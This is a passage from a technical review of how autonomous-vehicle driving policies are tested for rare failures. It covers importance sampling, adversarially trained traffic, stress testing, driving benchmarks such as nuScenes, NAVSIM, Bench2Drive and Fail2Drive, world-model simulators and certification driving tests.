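μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q instead of from normal traffic, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). So the tester can draw n runs from q and calculate

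estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the van brakes hard in one closure in 10,000, and the policy fails only in those closures, in one of every 100. Its failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes the van brake hard in half of all runs and gives each hard-braking run a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, the van brakes hard about 10,000 times and the policy fails about 100 times. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. Because the estimate is based on 100 failures, its standard error is about 10%, the same as for 100 million random runs.

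The method gives the right answer on average only if q(x) is above zero for every x that makes the policy fail. If the van braked hard in every run, 10,000 runs would be enough, but the tester would never see failures that happen when the van drives normally.

The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in normal traffic. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single run would give μ exactly. But constructing this q requires already knowing μ and which runs fail, so practical methods learn an approximation from earlier runs.

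They also have to keep the weights from varying too much. When a run involves many random choices, its weight is a product of many ratios, which can make the estimate as unstable as it is for long recorded drives. Liu and Feng say this is why most tests based on importance sampling handle only short scenes with few moving road users.

### Shifting the traffic in steps

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, approximated the ideal q with the cross-entropy method. They simulated 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, where the tested policy drove among five other cars controlled by a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. The simulator randomized each car's starting position, angle and speed, along with 404 of the network's weights, so that the drivers differed in style.

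The measure of danger was the shortest time to collision during a run, meaning the time until the car would hit something if nobody changed course. The method then works like this:

1. Run a batch of simulations, starting with normal traffic.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1% of runs.
3. Weight each of these by how likely it is in normal traffic relative to the traffic just used, so that plausible dangers count for more than far-fetched ones.
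4. Shift the traffic towards the weighted runs, and go back to step 1.

Even if the first batch contains no near-collisions, the search can start from the most dangerous 1% of its runs. After the last round, the tester runs a large batch in the most dangerous traffic found and applies the importance sampling formula. In this experiment, the search found traffic that boxed the car in, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

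O'Kelly and colleagues tested two driving policies in simulation, one that relied mainly on lidar and an end-to-end one that steered from camera images. Their method for seeking out rare failures produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of random runs, and the advantage was largest for the rarest events.

That comparison leaves out the runs spent on the search. For the rarest event tested with the lidar policy, 100,000 runs in the shifted traffic gave a rate of 20 per million with a standard error of 9, compared with a standard error of 14 for 100,000 random runs. But the search had already used 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. By the formula for random sampling, 600,000 random runs would have brought the standard error down to about 5, so for this one estimate the search used more runs than it saved. The search did better with the camera policy, where it needed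 only 20,000 runs. A further 50,000 gave a standard error of 18 per million, while 70,000 random runs would have given about 30. Saving runs also matters more with the camera policy, because each run took about 15 times as long.

### Training other cars to be dangerous at the right moment

The cross-entropy method fixes the other drivers' habits at the start of a run. A more flexible approach lets another car decide during the run when to cut in or brake. Reinforcement learning can train that car, but the training signal comes only from crashes, and almost nothing that happens on a simulated road affects whether one occurs.

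Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), dealt with this by removing the uneventful moments from the training data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, describes these as the long spans when other road users behave in responsible, expected ways. The steps are:

1. Build a model of normal traffic from recorded driving. For every tenth of a second, it gives the probability of each manoeuvre each car might make.
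2. At each moment, estimate roughly how likely the tested car is to crash within the next second or so. Drop the moments when nothing the other cars do would matter, and join up the rest.
3. Train a network on what remains. It sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, while all the others drive normally.
4. Test the policy in this traffic, and weight each crash by the product of the ratios.

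The last step stays manageable because only one car departs from normal behaviour, and only at a few moments, so nearly all the ratios in the product are 1 or close to it.

Removing uninformative moments helps because they add only noise to the training signal. Liu and Feng showed that, if the noise is about equally strong at all moments, its variance falls in proportion to the share of data removed. In an experiment whose only aim was to cause crashes, Feng and colleagues dropped 99.3% of the moments, which should remove about 99.3% of the variance. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task. The remaining data must include near misses as well as crashes, since the network has to learn what distinguishes them.

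The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The baseline is random testing in normal traffic.

| Test | Random tests | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
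| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in normal traffic to check that the two methods agreed. The crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, or about 37 crashes. In the trained traffic, 3.15 million tests produced about 10,000 crashes, each weighted on average as one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The weighted results matched those from normal traffic for the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speed of impact. But with 37 crashes, the normal-traffic estimate of the overall rate is precise only to within about 27% at 90% confidence, and the estimates for each type of crash are less precise, so a moderate error could have gone unnoticed.

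The track results cover less of the driving task, though they look the most impressive. A Lincoln running Autoware drove on a real road among virtual cars. It received their positions by radio, so the test didn't show whether its sensors would have detected them. The researchers also simplified the model of normal traffic, because with the full model even the accelerated test would have taken about 10,000 laps.

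These counts exclude the runs used to train the traffic. A developer can reuse the trained traffic for several policies if it works for all of them. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model with their trained traffic, without retraining the traffic, and the test was still about 1,000 times faster than random testing. Developers who update their software every few weeks may therefore be able to keep using the same traffic, although an update could introduce a weakness that the old traffic rarely exposes.

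### Finding a crash without knowing how often it happens

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. A search algorithm controlled how one or two pedestrians accelerated and how much noise there was in the car's sensor readings. Its score for a run had two parts:

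- At each step it lost points according to how unusual its choices were. A pedestrian who suddenly sprints costs more than one who speeds up a little.
- If the run ended without a collision, it lost at least 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The large penalty pushes the search towards collisions, and the step-by-step penalty steers it towards the most plausible of them. The distance term helps early on, before any run has hit anyone, by rewarding near misses.

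Koren and colleagues tested a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which is a formula for following traffic, not a learned policy. The model ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the search caused collisions by sending them out quickly from the kerb. Of the two search algorithms compared, deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it used fewer simulator steps. This gain is over another search method, so it isn't comparable with the speed-ups over random testing. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) says the main attraction of this kind of testing is that it finds failures without having to simplify the scene.

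In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) point out that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes the car couldn't have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and to find them repeatedly. They changed the score so that a crash counts only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety beforehand. The car was blameless in most of the crashes found with the original score, but with the new score it had behaved improperly in all of them, and in most cases for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. To reduce repetition, they also rewarded crashes whose paths differ from those already found.

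Finding a crash doesn't tell us how often the policy fails, even if the crash is clearly the car's fault. Suppose the most likely crash has a probability of one in 10 million. If the policy can also crash in 1,000 other ways, each with a probability of one in 20 million, the total probability of a crash is about one in 20,000. A search that found only the most likely crash would miss 99.8% of the risk. O'Kelly and colleagues similarly object that when a method just looks for crashes, without linking them to likelihood, engineers can't tell which failures to fix first.

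A search that finds no crashes doesn't give a failure rate either. If 3,000 random runs end without a crash, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 1,000. The rule doesn't apply to 3,000 runs chosen by a search algorithm, because they aren't a random sample of traffic and the search may have missed the situations that cause crashes.

Recent work has mostly made the search more controllable. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained an "examiner" car with a dial for aggression. The dial is an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, and the main part of the examiner's reward is

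sin α × (obstruction of the tested car) + cos α × (its own smooth progress)

At 0 degrees the examiner aims only to make progress along the road, and at 90 degrees it aims only to get in the way. A tester can increase the angle gradually at a junction, at a merge or on a highway and note where each policy starts to fail. The reward includes penalties for collisions and breaches of driving norms, but it doesn't account for how often human drivers behave like an examiner set to 60 degrees. Testers can therefore use the results to rank policies by how much aggression they tolerate, but not to predict crashes per million miles.

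*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses the same shortage of training signal as Feng and colleagues. It proposes using a risk field, a measure of danger around the car, to give feedback throughout the run, rather than deleting uneventful moments as they did. Like the MIT and NVIDIA method for choosing tests, it is meant to find failures, not to measure how often they occur in traffic.

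One realistic failure may be enough to refute a claim that a driving policy is competent in every class of scenario, but we need to know how often failures occur to assess its average harm.

### When an estimate is falsely low

Importance sampling gives a failure rate, but that rate can be far too low without any sign of trouble in the results. Feng and colleagues found that their estimated crash rate was too low when the traffic network trained only on runs it had generated itself. If the network happens to avoid some type of crash, that type drops out of its training data, and avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate also makes the estimate look steadier. The researchers fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging rule that introduced a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

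*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proved that the danger is general. Its theorem concerns a failure that can happen in two ways when the tester samples around only one of them. In the lane closure example, let X be the van's acceleration, measured in standard deviations from its average and following a bell curve. The policy fails if the van surges into the gap (X ≥ 4) or brakes very sharply (X ≤ −3.5). In normal traffic, the surge has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 and the sharp braking 23 in 100,000, so the failure rate is about 26 in 100,000.

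Suppose the tester has found only the surge, and draws X from a bell curve centred on 4. About half the runs end in failure. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000 with an apparent standard error of 2%, but the true rate is eight times higher.

The estimator is still unbiased, because q is above zero everywhere. But the chance of drawing a value below −3.5 from this curve is about 3 in 100 trillion, and such a run would have a weight in the billions. Over an unlimited number of runs, those rare, enormous weights would bring the average up to the true probability. In any test a developer could run, they never appear, and nothing in the results shows that they are missing. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, stress that the usual diagnostic checks don't catch this.

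The first of these papers also measured the effect in a two-dimensional example with two separate failure regions. A cross-entropy search that used a single bell curve found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, while its apparent error was mostly below 5%. Using two bell curves solved the problem, but a tester with a black-box driving policy doesn't know how many to use.

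The proposed remedy is to calculate bounds on the failure rate instead of estimating it directly. This requires an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity: if the policy fails in one situation, it also fails in any situation that is at least as extreme in every respect. For example, if the policy succeeds when the van brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 10 metres away, it must also succeed when the van brakes more gently from further away. One successful run therefore rules out failure in many milder situations. All remaining situations count as possible failures. They include every real failure, along with some situations the policy would handle, so their total probability is an upper bound on the failure rate.

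The set usually has a jagged edge, which makes its probability hard to estimate, so the method trains a neural network to produce a smoother boundary and moves that boundary outwards until it encloses the whole set. An optimisation program then finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged set, and the tester samples around every such point so that no part is missed. Working from the failed runs instead gives a lower bound.

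Arief and colleagues searched for rare crashes in simulations of a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model as it followed a human driver for a minute. The driver in front changed acceleration at random every four seconds. Random simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. A simple cross-entropy search gave a steady estimate of the crash rate, but it was probably too low, because better methods gave higher estimates. They calculated that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million would take about 400 seconds with the new method and 3.7 months with random simulation.

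The monotonicity assumption is hard to justify for a learned driving policy. It is close to the property that Li, Sifakis and colleagues called rationality, which none of the end-to-end systems they tested had. If a policy can cope when the van brakes hard but crash when it brakes gently, a successful run shows only that the policy can handle that exact situation, and the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. Arief and colleagues acknowledge this problem for tasks that aren't monotone, and suggest looking for a different way to describe the situations, under which the assumption would hold. Until somebody does that for end-to-end driving, the practical defence is to start searches from many different places and include ordinary random runs. Both make it less likely that a common failure goes unseen, but neither gives a guarantee.

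### The model of normal traffic

Every weight has p(x), the probability of an event in normal traffic, in its numerator. In the first lane-closure example, the van brakes hard in one closure in 10,000. If the real figure is one in 2,000, the true failure rate is five in a million instead of one, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. If a crash requires three independent unusual moves, and the model makes each half as likely as it should be, the errors multiply and the estimate is eight times too low.

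The models of other road users used so far range from crude to fairly detailed. In the model Koren and colleagues used, pedestrians keep a steady course on average, whatever the car does. The researchers left a more realistic model to future work. Feng and colleagues built their model from two large sets of recorded driving. It covers how other vehicles move on roads of different shapes, but not weather, roadworks or objects on the road. O'Kelly and colleagues add that recordings of people driving among other human drivers don't show how they would behave around an automated car.

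The curse of rarity applies here too, because recordings seldom contain the manoeuvres that matter most. To learn the frequency of a one-in-a-million manoeuvre to within 10%, researchers need about 100 examples of it, and so about 100 million occasions on which a driver could have made it. Liu and Feng warn that, with probabilities this small, even a tiny absolute error in the model can be fatal. Still, researchers can gather these data by watching ordinary traffic, without putting the new policy on the road, and the data stay useful after a software update, which can make test miles obsolete.

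A developer can also check how much the estimated failure rate depends on the traffic model without repeating any simulations. The policy fails in the same simulated runs whatever traffic is assumed, so only the runs' weights need recalculating. In the lane-closure example, the same 100 failures give a rate of one in a million if hard braking happens once in 10,000 closures, and five in a million if it happens once in 2,000. This range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure with a 10% margin, provided that the simulated traffic included the relevant manoeuvres often enough.

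An accurate traffic model matters less for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous scenes efficiently when the model is inaccurate. An engineer can fix a failure without knowing its exact frequency, as long as real road users could behave as they do in the simulation and the simulated camera images are realistic enough for the policy to react as it would on the road.

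## What driving benchmarks and learned simulators can show

Most driving policies in research papers never drive on a public road. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test scenes with a scoring rule. Anyone can repeat a benchmark, but the score depends heavily on how the test works, and the most popular test of the early 2020s measured very little about driving.

### How a model without cameras matched the leaders

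That test used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, mainly from Boston and Singapore. In this open-loop test, the policy receives sensor data up to some moment and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The main score, the L2 error, is the average distance between the predicted positions and the ones the human driver reached.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no camera or lidar data, and called it "an impractical toy". Its input was 21 numbers: twelve for the car's recent positions and headings, six for its velocity and acceleration, and three for a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two leading end-to-end policies that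 use cameras.

The test sets the command to "turn left" if the human driver moves more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds, so the command gives the network partial information about the path it has to predict.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions, kept only speed, acceleration, yaw angle and the command, and still got an error of just 0.35 metres. They attribute this to nuScenes being 73.9% straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. They also fed VAD blank images, and its perception failed completely but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set the car's speed to 100 metres per second instead, the paths became absurd.

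The usual second score, the collision rate, was also flawed because it divided the road into half-metre squares, so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions. Li and colleagues added a check for paths that cross the kerb, on which the camera-less network did worse than UniAD, at 2.9% against 1.6%. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reasonably concludes that open-loop tests aren't meaningless and that the fault lies in the choice of data and scores. Open-loop tests are also much faster to run.

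Still, L2 error is a poor guide to closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven policies. UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst closed-loop score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and score, though the seven pairs in its table give −0.14. Seven policies are too few to distinguish either figure from zero. The paper also cites research at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures, but only among networks of the same design. A developer might therefore use open-loop error to compare versions of one policy.

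### Scoring plans for safety instead of imitation

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps real recordings but scores a plan by its consequences. The policy receives real camera images and plans four seconds of driving. Software then moves the car along that plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC drops below 1 if the car causes a collision, and DAC drops to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures whether the ride is comfortable, and EP measures how much progress the car makes. A plan that hits a road worker scores 0. A plan that stops before the cones and makes no progress can score 7/12, or 58%.

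The standard test set has 12,146 scenes. Wang and colleagues list a best score of 93.5 out of 100. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that its policy, DrivoR, outperformed all other methods and came close to human drivers. But a policy plans only once per scene and nothing reacts to it, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it an open-loop test with better scoring.

The better scoring helps. For eight policies, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The collision term alone had a correlation of only 0.45, probably because the eight policies' scores on it were so close, between 97.8 and 99.5.

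The clearest exception was a policy called SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive in this comparison leaves slow driving out of the main score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the policies that beat it.

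The second version of NAVSIM adds a test of recovery. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works:

1. The policy plans four seconds from a recorded scene. This time other vehicles react, using a simple car-following formula.
2. Before any policy takes the test, the researchers render images from other positions around the point the human driver reached, such as half a metre further left. The policy plans again from each of these positions.
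3. The second-stage scores count for more the closer their starting positions are to where the policy's first plan ended. Their weighted average multiplies the first score.

The images come from Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that software can render from new angles. A policy that drifts left therefore has to plan from the view it would get from its new position.

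Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners both this way and in the closed-loop nuPlan simulator. The two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the score from a single plan. But those planners received exact positions from the simulator instead of images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rendered images are realistic enough. The hardest NAVSIM test set has 450 scenes, and according to *SV-WAM* (2026), every method scores markedly lower on it.

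### Closed-loop scores close to the ceiling

Bench2Drive runs entirely in a closed loop in the CARLA simulator. Its 220 routes average 150 metres, according to *CLEAR* (2026), and each contains one dangerous scenario. The scenarios fall into 44 classes, with five routes per class. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light. A policy that finished every route but hit one vehicle on each would score 60. The success rate counts only routes finished without such an offence.

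In *ROSE-Drive* (November 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues added a small vision-language model, a library of driving skills and a safety filter to an end-to-end policy called AutoMoT. They reported that the driving score rose from 89.68 to 97.71, with success on 204 of the 220 routes. A rule-based driver given the exact position of everything in the simulator scored 97.02 and succeeded on 203 routes.

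These scores leave little room for improvement, but they rest on few tests. If a policy passes all five routes in a class, we can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than 45% of such situations. Passing all 220 routes would put its overall failure rate below about 1.4%, but only for situations that resemble a random draw from the benchmark's mix.

The whole benchmark covers about 20 miles, which a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers in three seconds. Most of the fleet's miles are uneventful, so it is fairer to compare the number of encounters with the listed kinds of situation. If each car averages 25 miles per hour and has one such encounter every five minutes, the fleet has about 270,000 a day, against 220 in the benchmark. NAVSIM's 12,146 four-second plans add up to 13.5 hours of driving, which the same fleet completes in under a minute.

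### When the test does some of the driving

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns a policy's planned path into steering, can ignore that path and steer towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. This can hide a policy's drift or cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

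When the researchers stopped the controller from doing this, UniAD's score on ten routes fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. They also tested a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the route points, and it scored 48.57, close to both policies' scores under the default settings. Ten routes is a tiny sample, but a fall as large as UniAD's is hard to attribute to chance.

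The benchmark's comfort score counted comfortable seconds, so a car that got stuck kept raising its score. Across eight policies, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still.

Scores for the same policy also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues list UniAD at 45.81 on Bench2Drive, while *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) lists it at 38.69. Differences in software versions and settings may explain part of the gap, and so may chance, since closed-loop results vary from run to run. Few papers report that variation, and Huang and colleagues ran each configuration only once when they compared versions of their system. Even if results didn't vary between runs, a success rate of 93% on 220 routes would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points if the routes are a random sample, so the one-route lead over the rule-based driver is too small to show a real difference.

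### What happens when the situations change

A high Bench2Drive score could also come from familiarity with the test's scenarios and towns. The official training set covers the same 44 scenario classes, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that policies are trained in the same towns where they are tested. It compares this to a robotaxi service confined to a mapped area. The benchmark can be a fair test for such a service, but it gives little evidence of how a policy would drive in a new city.

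*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) directly measured the effect of unfamiliar situations, using 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair share the same road, traffic and goal, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other an altered version from one of 17 new classes. For example, an animal might replace a pedestrian, or a cone might stand harmlessly in the next lane.

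Across seven learned policies, success rates averaged 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the standard ones, in relative terms. The success rate of a rule-based driver given exact positions fell by only 1.8%, so the altered routes were solvable. Success rates fell most when the policy needed a different behaviour, such as stopping and waiting because vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one such case, TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

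The most extreme scenario put a wall across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest policies fell from almost perfect scores to zero. A car is unlikely to meet such a wall in traffic, but the result still points to a gap in what TransFuser++ learned. It uses lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it, so its failure suggests that it had learned to stop for familiar objects but not to avoid solid objects in general.

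Some scores changed greatly even on Fail2Drive's standard routes, which place familiar scenarios on different stretches of road. The policy Orion scored 77.8 on Bench2Drive but 53.0 on these routes, while SimLingo lost only 2.5 points.

The results for AutoMoT show how much a driving score depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Test routes | AutoMoT alone | With ROSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, version 0.0.3 | 220 | 89.7 | 97.7 |
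| Bench2Drive, version 0.0.4 | 220 new routes | 84.3 | 97.7 |
| Fail2Drive | 200 | 74.8 | 87.4 |
| Longest6 | 36, each 1 to 2 km | 25 | 52 |

Huang and colleagues used failures on the first three benchmarks to improve the added software, and AI coding agents did much of the rewriting. On the version 0.0.3 routes they had set aside, AutoMoT alone already scored 97.63, and the full system scored 97.91. So almost all of the gain on that version came from routes they had worked on. Version 0.0.4 provides better evidence, because the system raised AutoMoT's score there from 84.3 to 95.1 before they had worked on any of its routes. That shows the improvements carry over to new routes, though within the same 44 classes.

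On Fail2Drive, the system reached a success rate of 96.5% with another policy, BridgeDrive. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios. Huang and colleagues did not change the networks' weights, but they used those scenarios to revise the rest of the system, so the 96.5% no longer measures how it handles surprises. Before the revision, the system with AutoMoT succeeded on 82% of routes, up from 64% for AutoMoT alone.

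Nobody tuned the system on Longest6, where each route contains between 5 and 21 dangerous scenarios. Much of the drop in scores there comes from penalties multiplying across scenarios. If AutoMoT kept 89.7% of its score at each of 13 scenarios, it would finish with 0.897¹³, or 24%, close to its actual score of 25. The same calculation for the full system gives 0.977¹³, or 74%, but it scored 52. This rough calculation suggests that part of the improvement on Bench2Drive doesn't carry over to longer drives.

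There is less evidence about reactive traffic. *NAVSIM* found that its scores agreed with closed-loop scores about equally well whether or not other vehicles reacted in the closed-loop tests. But these reactions can matter a lot in individual situations. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a benchmark that recreates in CARLA 800 traffic scenarios recorded at 15 real junctions. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. For example, at a lane closure, a replayed van would run into a car that merged in front of it, even if the real driver would have braked.

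### How a network generates a situation nobody recorded

People build CARLA's streets by hand, and its images differ from real ones in ways that may affect driving. *Bench2Drive-Plan* gave camera images to five planners that already knew the exact position of everything nearby. The images did not consistently help in CARLA, but they helped three of the five planners on NAVSIM, which uses real images. Real images may contain useful cues that are missing from CARLA's.

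Rebuilding recorded scenes, as Cao and colleagues did, gives more realistic images, but only of places a car has already driven through. A world model goes further. It is a neural network that learns from recorded driving to predict

P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, uₜ)

where o stands for the sensor readings at each moment and u for the car's action. To test a policy on a lane closure in snow, a developer could proceed like this:

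1. Start the world model with a few seconds of a recorded approach to a lane closure on a dry day.
2. Ask for snow, in words or through some other control the model accepts.
3. Let the model generate the next camera images, and pass them to the policy.
4. Feed the policy's action back to the model, which generates the images that follow from it. Repeat until the car is past the cones.

The model may be able to simulate a snowy lane closure even if the recordings show snow and lane closures only separately. But the combination would be extrapolated from the recordings, and nothing guarantees that it would be accurate. Snow hides lane markings and lengthens braking distances, and a model could draw convincing snow while letting the car brake as if the road were dry.

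Wayve's GAIA models generate driving video that responds to the car's actions, and later versions also let developers control the weather and other vehicles. Tesla has described a network that generates video for all of the car's cameras, which lets engineers rerun an old failure with new software. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce lidar readings as well as camera images.

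### Checking whether the simulation is right

A realistic simulator needs realistic images and realistic behaviour, and Guan and colleagues say developers must validate the two separately. To test the images, developers can regenerate a recorded drive and check whether the policy acts the same on the generated images as on the real ones. To test the behaviour, they can compare the speeds, gaps and braking of simulated vehicles with those in real traffic.

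Researchers have mostly measured agreement between one simulation and another. NAVSIM predicts Bench2Drive rankings fairly well, and pseudo-simulation predicts nuPlan scores, but neither result involves a car on a road. Comma.ai's lane-keeping tests also took place in a simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their results transfer to real driving. A low score in simulation is still useful because it can expose a fault worth checking in a real car, but a high score is weaker evidence because the simulator may leave out whatever would have caused a failure.

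Quality checks can remove difficult conditions from a benchmark. Before rebuilding scenes for NAVSIM, Cao and colleagues discarded recordings with water droplets on the lens or strong flare, and afterwards they discarded rebuilt scenes that looked poor. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs clean images, but droplets and flare might also cause a camera-based policy to miss a cone.

### The doubt about rare situations

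Guan and colleagues warn that a world model's predictions may become inaccurate in the rare situations where planning most depends on them. The obvious reason is the curse of rarity. A model trained on only three examples of a van swerving into a closed lane has little basis for predicting a fourth.

Average measures of realism won't reveal the problem. If one test clip in 10,000 shows such a swerve and the model gets it completely wrong, average accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

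A less obvious reason is that recordings show how people respond to human drivers, who choose when to act. Suppose a developer has recordings of 1,000 merges, and in 950 of them the van had already slowed to let the car in. A model could learn from these that vans make room when a car merges. If the policy then forces its way in front of a van that hasn't slowed, the model may generate a van that brakes, and the test would miss the fault it should find. Only 50 of the recordings show what happens when the van hasn't slowed first, and in many of those the human driver probably had some other reason to expect a gap.

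Developers mainly reply that a world model doesn't have to learn only from driving. Waymo argues that Genie 3 has learned about the world from a large, varied collection of videos, so Waymo's simulator can depict things its fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This is a good answer to the shortage of images, but a weaker one about behaviour, since ordinary videos rarely show how a van driver reacts when a robotaxi cuts in. They also don't record what a lidar would have measured.

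Xu and colleagues recommend combining sources instead of relying on generated scenes alone. Recordings supply data from real traffic, and simulators with explicit rules let developers vary one condition at a time. In the merging example, a developer could replace the generated van with one programmed never to make room. The test would then show what the policy does if the van keeps going, without relying on the world model to predict whether the van would.

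Developers can also defend generated scenes by using them only to look for failures. An engineer can investigate a simulated failure that looks plausible, and a false alarm wastes only some time. A simulated success is less reliable evidence, because an error in the world model could have made the situation too easy.

A company with a large fleet could test its simulator on rare events by using real near misses left out of the world model's training data. It could start each simulation a few seconds before the near miss, with the same driving software, and count how often the near miss happens again. If the simulator reproduced only 20 of 100, its incident-free runs in similar situations would deserve little trust. Even a good result would cover only the kinds of rare event that the fleet has already encountered.

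## Tests and safety cases used to approve a vehicle

Before a car carries passengers without a driver, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Some of that evidence comes from a test of the whole system, much like a learner's driving test. The developer combines the results with road miles, simulations and engineering analyses in a written argument that the car is safe enough. In some places, a regulator reviews that argument before the car may drive itself.

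### A driving test in two parts

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that an outside tester could give to any automated car without knowing how it works. The first part checks individual skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across oncoming traffic or entering a roundabout. In the second part, the car drives whole laps in simulated traffic so that testers can estimate its crash rate.

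For the first part, the researchers reduced each skill to a scenario with a few numbers that a tester can set. A cut-in needs two, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. They chose the test cases as follows:

1. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded driving to learn which combinations of distance and speed occur in traffic.
2. For each combination, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers braked.
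3. They sorted the combinations into five levels of risk. A high-risk case requires braking as hard as the hardest 1% in the recordings.
4. They dropped trivial cases and those in which a collision was unavoidable, then spread test cases over the rest, more densely where the risk was higher.

The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides once. If it passes every case, the researchers certify the skill at a calculated level of confidence. The calculation assumes a car that passes one case would probably pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure in similar cases to zero.

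The conclusion drawn from these tests depends mostly on the assumption that a car that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones, which is doubtful. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that five of the eight driving systems they tested could pass a hard case and then crash in an easier one. Without the assumption, passing all 36 cut-in cases would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than 8% of cut-ins, and even that would require the cases to be a random sample.

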